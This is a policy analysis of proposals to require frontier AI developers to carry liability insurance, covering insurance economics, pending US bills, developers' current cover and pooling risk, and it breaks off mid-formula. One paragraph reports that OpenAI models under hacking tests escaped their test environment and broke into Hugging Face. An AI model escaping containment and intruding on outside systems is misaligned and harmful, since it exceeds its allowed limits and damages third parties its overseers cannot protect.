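# Requiring Frontier AI Developers to Carry Liability Insurance: Effects on the Insured Pool, Prices and Adverse Selection

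## What would an insurance mandate require of frontier AI developers?

An insurance mandate is a law that requires someone to hold liability insurance of a stated kind and minimum amount. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other US state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nuclear operators must also show that they can pay for harm they might cause. Several scholars now propose the same duty for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No such mandate has yet operated for frontier AI, so forecasts of its effects rest on insurance economics, the AI cover that insurers sell today, and the experience of other hazardous industries.

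### How liability insurance works

Under a liability policy, the insured pays a fee, called the premium, and the insurer agrees to pay damages that the insured owes to others. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, and the deductible is the part of a loss that the insured pays first. An exclusion removes some kind of loss from cover, such as losses from war.

Suppose a developer pays $2 million a year for a policy with a $100 million limit and a $5 million deductible. If a court awards $60 million against the developer, the developer pays $5 million and the insurer pays $55 million. If the award is $300 million, the insurer pays its $100 million limit and the developer pays the other $200 million, including the deductible. Many policies also set a lower limit for each underlying error. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives the example of a data breach that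 affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits. With a per-claim limit of $5 million, the insurer owes at most $5 million for the whole breach.

Commercial liability policies usually last a year, after which the insurer can change the price, add an exclusion or decline to renew. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. An insurer that sells a $100 million policy might pay the first $20 million of any loss itself and pass the rest to a reinsurer.

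Insurance depends on pooling, which means bearing many risks, and collecting many premiums, together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 workshops, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million fire. It should expect about ten fires a year, and between four and sixteen in most years, so it can charge each workshop a little more than $10,000. Now suppose the insured pool consists of five AI developers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 billion loss. The expected cost is $50 million a year, but in about 95 years out of 100 there is no loss, and a single loss equals twenty years of premiums at that rate. If the five developers share a technical weakness, one fault could also cause losses at several of them together. Insurers call these correlated losses, and pooling does not even them out.

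Two other problems come from what insurers cannot see. Adverse selection is the tendency of higher-risk buyers to take more insurance when insurers cannot tell them from lower-risk ones. Suppose half of all developers are careful and cost an insurer an average of $1 million each per year, while the careless half cost $5 million each. An insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge everyone $3 million. If the careful developers leave because that is too expensive, $3 million no longer covers the average cost of those who stay. Moral hazard is reduced care after buying insurance, as when a developer trims its safety testing because the insurer will now pay for accidents. Insurers respond with deductibles, inspections, prices based on each customer's conduct, and refusals to cover. Trout's article is about whether these efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages, and the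 case studies provide mixed evidence.

A captive is an insurance subsidiary that covers its own parent company. If a developer pays a $20 million premium to its captive, both the money and the risk stay in the corporate group. Trout expects the largest AI firms to meet a mandate this way if the law allows it.

### Why liability alone may deter too little

Liability law discourages harm by making the injurer pay for it, but this works only up to the amount the injurer can pay. A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court may award.

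Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has an AI model with a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. If the accident happens, the firm loses its $1 billion and goes bankrupt, and the victims go uncompensated for most of the remaining $9 billion. Expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $10 million. A safety measure that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so it would be worthwhile for society. But it would save the firm only $5 million a year, so a firm that considers only its own finances will not buy it.

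Insurance can change this calculation if the premium follows the risk. With full cover priced at the expected loss, the firm would pay $100 million a year without the safety measure and $50 million with it, so the measure would pay for itself. (A firm worth $1 billion may be unable to pay $100 million a year.) With less cover, the incentive shrinks. If the firm's assets are A, the policy limit is L and the harm is H, the firm takes into account roughly (A + L)/H of the harm, up to all of it. With a $2 billion policy, that share is three tenths. The measure would then save the firm $15 million, half of its $30 million cost. The limit would have to reach $5 billion before the firm had a financial reason to adopt the measure.

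The calculation also assumes that the insurer notices the safety measure and lowers the premium. If the insurer doesn't notice it, the policy gives the developer no added reason to take care. It even removes a reason to prevent smaller accidents, because an uninsured firm worth $1 billion would have to pay for a $500 million accident itself.

Trout cites studies of environmental liability, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling, as strong evidence that firms with little to lose take less care and that compulsory insurance can help. However, T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a firm near insolvency may spend freely on precautions, since the money would otherwise go to its victims. Steven Shavell, a leading theorist of accident law, noted that this matters less as accidents become less likely. It therefore gives little reason to expect such firms to guard against rare catastrophes.

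Trout assessed whether frontier developers are judgment-proof by asking if each could pay $20 billion, about the most that private insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could. Those assessments date from 2025, when Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion. According to Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue had reached $100 billion by July 2026, so a $20 billion judgment would be less of a threat to them today.

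In a large enough catastrophe, insurers would also be judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages they owed. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) uses the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States as a yardstick for an AI catastrophe. By Trout's figures, the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers is around $1.1 trillion.

Trout has come to think that developers' inability to pay large judgments is not the main problem with their incentives. Trout's gut answer is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run OpenAI and xAI much differently if each company had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The race for market share, the temptation to leave safety research to rivals, and overconfidence seem to Trout to matter more. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist in AI insurance,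 which did not fund the research.) If this is right, a mandate would help mostly because insurers inspect developers, set conditions and refuse coverage, and only secondarily because more money would be available to pay judgments. A captive insurer, which the developer itself owns, would provide neither the outside scrutiny nor the extra money.

### What a statute would have to settle

A liability policy pays only what the insured legally owes, so liability law limits what an insurance mandate can achieve. That law is unsettled for AI, with few precedents on whether the developer or the business using an AI agent must pay for damage the agent causes (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, October 2026). If courts seldom hold developers liable, compulsory policies will be inexpensive but have little effect.

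Legislators must then choose which developers the mandate covers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in July, contains thresholds they could use. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer has, over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A mandate limited to very large developers would miss some of the companies most likely to be judgment-proof. Extending it to all large developers would cover more of these companies, but they would also find the premium hardest to pay.

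Lawmakers have just as much choice over which harms to cover. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage, where the model helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, starts at 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries, which can accumulate over twelve months. It also covers serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These details would matter to insurers because a policy has to define what counts as one loss, and a year of scattered injuries is much harder to treat as one loss than an explosion is.

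The minimum amount of cover could range from about $100 million to $2 billion or more, the figures in the weaker and stronger of two designs that Trout compares. Trout thinks insurers are almost certain to exclude catastrophic harm if the statute lets them, and developers would then hold policies that satisfy the law but don't cover the harm it is meant to address. Lawmakers must also decide whether a captive counts as an insurer and how financially strong an outside insurer has to be.

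### Weil's proposal and the alternatives

In July 2026, Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston Law Center published a proposal to give insurers a role usually meant for auditors. He criticizes the use of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses to check whether developers meet safety goals. In the leading versions, developers choose and pay their own IVO, so they can shop for a lenient one. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they graded. Government could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but a government with enough expertise to identify them would have little need for IVOs.

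Under Weil's proposal, insurers would judge which models are safe, so government would not have to. Government would set the minimum cover that developers must carry in different circumstances, and check that insurers are solvent and follow ordinary rules of conduct. An insurer would have reason to judge safety carefully because it pays if the judgment is wrong, and it could use its own specialists or an outside evaluator. It could then write safety conditions into the policy and keep monitoring the developer while the policy runs.

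Policies would last a year and cover the developer's operations as a whole, not particular models. The existing policy would cover ordinary model updates. Developers would need a new assessment for a new frontier training run, for the public release of a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run it), and for capabilities beyond those already evaluated. Until there is a record of losses, insurers would base prices on what they can observe: training compute, safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys its models. They would charge more where the risk remained unclear, which Weil welcomes as a tax on opacity.

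History offers decent support for the idea that insurers who carry a risk will fund work to verify safety. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment, because they lost money when buildings burned. American car insurers fund crash research for a similar reason. Weil warns that carrying the risk is necessary for good verification but not sufficient, because developers must also bear some of the loss themselves and insurers must hold enough capital.

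Developers would still choose their insurer, so they could shop for a lenient one. Weil argues that a lenient insurer would lose money, which is convincing for frequent losses. But for rare losses, an insurer that underprices a 1 percent annual risk has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no claim in ten years, and it wins customers in the meantime. Trout documents that insurers have underpriced risks to gain market share before. Weil concedes the problem for the most extreme risks, where the premium is not a reliable measure of risk because the insurer could never pay the claim. He therefore asks for public oversight of those risks, and for insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be held accountable for false ones. The proposal leaves open the important question of where the insurable layer stops.

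Other proposals draw on the nuclear industry. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) would make developers alone liable for catastrophic events, without proof of fault but up to a ceiling, and require them to carry insurance. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) combines compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, with Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, through which developers would enforce standards on each other and share safety research.

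Some proposals pursue the same goal without requiring developers to buy insurance. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes shared residual liability, under which frontier developers would share liability for damage that the responsible firm cannot pay for, and might voluntarily set up mutual insurance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. CSIS proposes starting with an incident database and licensed verifiers, and keeping a federal backstop in reserve.

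### The law in December 2026

No US law in force appears to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The main state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to a California State Senate press release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, focused on liability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). The findings in the New York State Senate's bill text focus on standardized disclosure and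 prompt reporting of safety incidents.

California has since moved towards verifiers. The legislature passed SB 813, the state's IVO bill, on August 30 and the governor approved it on September 9 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), although Weil had written in July that it had failed. The law sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risk (MLex, 2026). In December, California legislators introduced two more bills, AB 1 and SB 27. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) lists their main terms as state-assigned evaluators, emergency orders to suspend a model, and limits on computing for AI research. State-assigned evaluators would also stop developers from choosing who evaluates them, without involving an insurer.

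In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require published safety frameworks, yearly audits and, for the very largest developers, assessment by licensed IVOs. Weil would like the Act to include an insurance duty but writes that this would take an amendment. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, but they had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a House Democrat floated a draft to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Anthropic has its own draft bill, which provides for testing, public disclosure, outside evaluators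 and a federal power to stop dangerous releases (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). The reported terms of these drafts do not include compulsory insurance. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm would impose strict liability on frontier AI developers without requiring them to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so victims would not have to prove fault. They could recover their full damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and contracts that shift the cost to customers would be void. A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), treats frontier models as products and their developers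 as manufacturers. Under the catastrophic-harm bill, victims could turn to the richest developer when several share responsibility, but a firm worth $1 billion that acted alone could lose no more than $1 billion, however strict the liability rule.

The effects of a mandate on the insurance market can therefore only be predicted. The prediction considered here is that a mandate would make the insured pool both larger and riskier in the short run (the first two annual policy periods), because it would bring in hazards that developers now leave uninsured or that insurers now turn away. In the medium run, the five or so years after that, developers would start to give up activities that nobody will insure. Weil would count some of that as the system working. Some parts of the prediction could also hold while others fail. For instance, if the statute accepts captives, the largest developers could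 comply without bringing any new risk to an outside insurer.

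## What liability cover do frontier developers have now?

The effect of a mandate depends on how much cover developers would hold without one. Insurers and their customers seldom publish policy terms, so there is little evidence. It suggests that a frontier developer can buy at most a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI risks, and that its policies exclude most catastrophes. Most news about AI insurance concerns a different market, cover for businesses that use AI. A hospital with a diagnostic chatbot and the company that trained the underlying model could owe very different damages, so evidence about one market may not apply to the other.

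### What the developers hold

Trout lists three relevant kinds of policy. Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay when a customer sues over faulty work, such as a bug that an AI agent wrote into the customer's code. Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury and damage to physical property, so it could pay if a model built into a machine hurt someone. Cyber insurance covers data breaches, and in unusual cases it might pay for a security hole that an agent created. Developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to do business with large companies.

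Few of these policies mention AI, so developers rely mostly on silent cover, which is possible cover under a policy that neither names nor excludes AI losses. In 2025, Trout reported that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, including copyright violations and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Courts also tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. But Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Supporters of a mandate worry most about harms of this kind.

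The best-known figure for a developer's own cover is OpenAI's. According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, bought through the broker Aon. Semafor noted that the newspaper's sources disagreed about the amount, so $300 million is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate. The figure is more than a year old. If it is right and the policy covers the harms named in a statute, OpenAI already meets the lowest minimum under discussion, $100 million. A $2 billion minimum would require almost seven times the reported $300 million.

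Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors shows that a single lawsuit can exceed cover of that size. CSIS describes the company as paying from its balance sheet, but insurance may have paid part of it. Semafor wrote that only some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, describes a settlement that the company's insurance "didn't fully pay for". How an insurer treats a copyright claim is also a poor guide to how it would treat claims over deaths or a power failure.

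On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It disclosed in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It added that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers also reports rising costs for insuring directors and officers, and uncapped indemnities (promises to cover someone else's losses). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely a disaster is, though it is better evidence that Anthropic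 doubts it could buy enough cover for one.

According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. An insurance policy the size of OpenAI's would add about 0.2 percent to that. Anthropic could now pay the $20 billion judgment that Trout used as a test in 2025, although it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. For a developer this rich, a few hundred million dollars of insurance barely changes how much victims could collect.

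Some developers also insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them since the 2010s for parts of their cyber and platform liability, according to CSIS. Captives often pass part of their risk to reinsurers, and only the reinsured part is backed by outside money.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A customer that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $10 million because of a faulty answer could recover at most $200,000. CSIS describes Anthropic's terms as comparable. The main exception is intellectual property, where both companies indemnify customers.

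Contract terms generally don't bind people who never signed them. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper in September. It is unclear whose insurance would pay for such a break-in. For example, a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does. An insurance mandate would be aimed largely at harm to outsiders like Hugging Face, where existing cover is least clear.

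### The retreat from silent cover

Ordinary business policies used to absorb AI losses because nothing in them ruled it out, as Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains. Insurers are now changing the wording. Most American general liability insurers build on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional endorsements, which are additions that alter a policy, to exclude generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's summary of them:

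- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

According to Lyons, the CG 40 47 endorsement defines generative AI broadly, as any machine-based learning system that was trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. A restaurant chain that uses a chatbot for bookings would lose a small part of its cover under this endorsement, but a frontier developer would lose nearly all the cover that matters, because generative AI is its business. The developer's general liability policy would still cover ordinary accidents, such as a visitor falling down the office stairs.

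Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer might be able to refuse payment just because a plaintiff alleges that AI was used. Other insurers cover AI losses but set a lower limit for them. For example, a $10 million cyber policy might cover only $500,000 of losses that involve AI.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insurers that file for exclusions may not use them. AIG, for one, won approval but said it had no current plans to use them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that insurers would probably go on to adopt the exclusions, but that nobody would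 know how widely until policies came up for renewal. CSIS thinks the next round of renewals could be the first in which exclusions are the norm.

John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, criticised the retreat in October, saying that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers make money by arranging cover, so they have reason to dislike exclusions. ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting another set of exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. That month the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), working with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents falls under silent cover that nobody has priced. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so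 it gains if buyers distrust silent cover. But if its estimate is roughly right, widespread use of the exclusions would remove most of the cover that now exists for agents.

### Why insurers hold back

CSIS explains the retreat with the Berliner criteria, nine tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk, which the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025. It drew on a survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries and found that AI failed three of the tests, came under strain on five and passed one. CSIS's detailed discussion names the three failures as maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. (Its list of key judgments has loss frequency in place of average loss, and six strained criteria instead of five.)

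Maximum possible loss is a problem because one fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Information asymmetry is also a problem because customers know far more than insurers about which models they run and how carefully they supervise them. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion because insurers collect so little data about their customers' use of AI.

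On average loss, CSIS cites a range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, in the case against Anthropic. The range also includes a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup and a $110 million defamation claim against Google. These cases involve different kinds of parties. Air Canada was using a chatbot, Arup was the victim of a fraud, and only Google and Anthropic faced claims as developers, each for more than $100 million. An insurer that priced developers separately would face a narrower range, although two cases are far too few to set a premium.

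Information asymmetry takes a different form for developers. An insurer knows which models OpenAI runs but has no way to judge what the newest ones can do. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted users in April 2026, underwriters could not examine it. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that restricted releases and saturated public benchmarks had left the market unable to evaluate frontier models.

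Cover is in short supply despite strong demand, at least from businesses that use AI. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 90 percent of respondents wanted cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. For developers, the clearest limit is capacity, the amount of capital that insurers will commit to a risk. A large company can buy several billion dollars of property or marine cargo cover, whereas CSIS puts the visible limit for frontier developers in the low hundreds of millions.

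### The specialist sellers

A few firms sell policies that expressly cover AI. Munich Re has offered the oldest, aiSure, since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the AI system does worse. The buyer can claim without showing that anyone was negligent, but the policy covers measurable failures in a defined system, not open-ended liability for whatever a general-purpose model might do.

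Armilla covers hallucinations, poor performance and regulatory violations, with limits of up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million. Testudo, which began selling in January 2026, covers medium and large businesses that use generative AI against lawsuits. In June, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. The newest entry is a set of endorsements from the cyber insurer Coalition that affirm cover for businesses, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (December 2, 2026).

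CSIS says that limits in this market top out at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That may be plenty for a company whose chatbot misquotes a price, but matching the cover that OpenAI reportedly has would take six policies of AIUC's maximum size. Those six policies might also draw on some of the same capital, since Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are agencies that sell policies on behalf of other insurers, many of them at Lloyd's of London.

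Insurers are willing to cover some companies that build models, but not at the scale of a frontier developer. AIUC's customers include ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation models. An endorsement that AXA XL launched in 2024 covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use services such as ChatGPT. Insurers find it easier to check a customer that controls the model.

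In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist explain why smaller AI vendors buy insurance. In late 2023, Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and OpenAI, Adobe and others soon made similar promises. Small vendors lacked the funds to make such promises credible, so they bought insurance to win contracts. The article also concedes that there are no good risk models for frontier systems. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, which is trying to build such models, so they have a commercial reason to stress the gap. Even so, the small amounts of cover available to frontier developers fit their account.

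### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of this market. It compares 55 threats, taken largely from the catalogues of the security organisations OWASP and MITRE, with 26 insurance items. The threats include prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), deepfake fraud, and model drift (a system getting worse as the world departs from its training data). The insurance items are 14 products or endorsements that expressly cover AI, six older types of policy, and six sets of exclusions.

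This makes 1,430 pairs of a threat and an insurance item. Three people coded each pair independently, using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and the trade press. AI models helped find sources and check consistency. The coders settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code where doubt remained. The results describe the market in May 2026.

| Code | What it means | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
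|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public material expressly covers the threat | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | Neither clearly covered nor excluded | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | Public wording removes the threat from cover | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No position | Unrelated product or too little evidence | 969 | 67.8% | n/a |

Leung and colleagues warn that they measured what insurers say publicly, not what a contract would pay. If a web page named hallucination as a covered risk, they coded it as affirmative, even though the policy might contain conditions that rule out most claims. They call the affirmative count an upper bound and expect a study of actual contracts to find substantially less cover.

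The 52.7 percent figure also depends on how the table is built. AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo account for 137 of the 243 affirmative codes, mainly because they describe their products in broad terms. The researchers coded the Verisk exclusions narrowly, as removing only three threats, while W. R. Berkley's main exclusion removes 39. If the Verisk wording turned out to be as broad as Berkley's, and the extra 36 pairs currently have no position, affirmative codes would fall to 49 percent of the total. The count is also not weighted by policy limit, so a $50 million policy counts the same as one with a tiny limit.

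The Geneva Association mapped 14 AI risks against eight standard lines of corporate insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. CSIS uses this to illustrate insurers' retreat, and it seems to contradict Leung and colleagues' map. But a business needs only one policy to cover a given loss. Cyber insurance, for example, need not cover discrimination in hiring when employment insurance already does. Leung and colleagues would leave many such combinations blank, and they also include specialist products. The Geneva map may also be out of date, because it showed general liability and product policies still covering injuries from defective AI, and the ISO endorsements now let insurers remove that cover.

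The 55-threat study is most useful for showing which types of risk sellers claim to cover. Several claim to cover hallucination, copyright infringement and data poisoning, but none claims to cover employees' unauthorised use of AI tools. How widely a risk is covered has little to do with how often it causes harm. In a companion paper that uses 3,054 public incidents, the researchers found seven affirmative codes for model drift and no recorded incidents, but only three affirmative codes for deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift is gradual, however, and may seldom reach the news. The researchers have no data on claims, because Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years.

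The study is mainly about businesses that use AI. None of its eight groups of threats is devoted to models that help someone build a weapon, which is a central concern of the proposed laws on catastrophic risk. It does include the failure of a model that many companies depend on, but the researchers found no product that covers the resulting losses across all those companies. The study's more encouraging results don't apply to developers. Hallucination passes all six of the researchers' tests of insurability, partly because one company's loss from a bad answer is usually independent of another's, but the model's developer could face claims over all of those losses.

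## How much would a mandate enlarge the pool of insured risk?

In 2024, Trout argued that compulsory insurance for frontier developers "further spreads risk" and so keeps premiums down. Insurance economics supports this only if the new policyholders' losses are largely independent of each other. An insured pool can grow in firms, dollars of cover or independent risks, and growth in one need not bring growth in the others. Doubling one developer's policy limit, for example, adds only cover. Insuring a hundred hospitals that all use the same diagnostic model adds a hundred firms but may add little more than one independent risk.

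### How many firms would a mandate bind?

A mandate would probably borrow its thresholds from existing law. California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as the National Law Review explains. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. Neither the act nor the state's announcement names the companies covered, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out. But large developers must register with New York by January 1, 2027, so the state should soon have a list.

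Public evidence suggests that a narrow mandate would currently bind between five and about a dozen companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counts OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) among the top frontier developers. The same five published or updated safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Those three easily pass the revenue test, so the laws cover them if they have trained a large enough model. Others on the list, such as Magic and Cohere, are much smaller.

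That number may not rise much even as developers release more large models. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* once counted only three models above California's thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. But one developer can release many models, and under Weil's proposal a single policy would cover them all. California must also review its definitions every year, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes, so legislators could raise the thresholds as more companies reach them.

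The leading developers already have some insurance, so a mandate would increase the amount of coverage much more than the number of insured firms. Suppose five developers each hold the $300 million of coverage that OpenAI reportedly has, or $1.5 billion in total. A $2 billion minimum would raise the total to $10 billion without adding any policyholders. A $100 million minimum would add nothing, unless the statute also required insurers to cover harms they now exclude.

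Legislators could instead extend the mandate to businesses that deploy AI, such as banks, hospitals and retailers. This would bring in thousands of firms, but most of them already buy liability insurance of some kind. The mandate would mainly keep AI losses covered under those policies at a time when insurers are excluding them. Trout would rather require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes than require many firms to carry shallower coverage. That preference is based on where insurers can improve safety, but the narrower mandate would spread risk across fewer firms.

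### Eight large policies or 800 small ones

Suppose a mandate binds eight developers, each carries a policy with a $500 million limit, and any loss uses up the whole limit. Four of the developers have a 1 percent chance of a loss each year, and the other four have a 5 percent chance. Together, the safer four cost insurers an average of $20 million a year and the riskier four cost $100 million, so total expected losses are $120 million a year.

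Actual losses in a given year would almost never be close to the expected $120 million. If the developers' losses are independent, insurers pay nothing in about 78 years out of 100, $500 million in about 20, and at least $1 billion in the other two. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically differ from the average, is about $240 million, twice the expected loss.

Suppose the same $4 billion of cover were spread over 800 firms with $5 million each and independent losses. Half the firms have a 1 percent annual chance of loss and half have a 5 percent chance. Expected losses are still $120 million a year, but the standard deviation falls to about $24 million. In 95 years out of 100, insurers would pay between about $70 million and $170 million.

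The difference affects the price because insurers must hold enough money for bad years. To pay every claim in 99 years out of 100, they would need about $180 million for the 800 firms and $1 billion for the eight developers. Investors expect a return on that money, so the developers would pay more for cover even though expected losses are the same.

Insurers can partly solve this problem by dividing each policy among themselves. If 40 insurers each took an equal share of all eight developers' policies, a single $500 million loss would cost each insurer $12.5 million. A large insurer loses far more than that to hurricanes and car crashes. Insurers already share other large and unusual risks this way, including nuclear plants. So a pool of eight developers is large enough to insure, provided that enough insurers take part and AI losses are unrelated to the rest of their business.

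The second condition is reasonable for, say, a defamation claim against a chatbot's developer, but much less so for a catastrophe. If an AI system carried out a cyberattack that shut down a power grid, the same insurers could face claims under cyber, property and business-interruption policies in the same week.

### Why AI losses would arrive together

Independence also matters within the pool. Suppose there are n identical insureds. The losses of each have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and the losses of any two have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average loss per insured is then

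σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) r]

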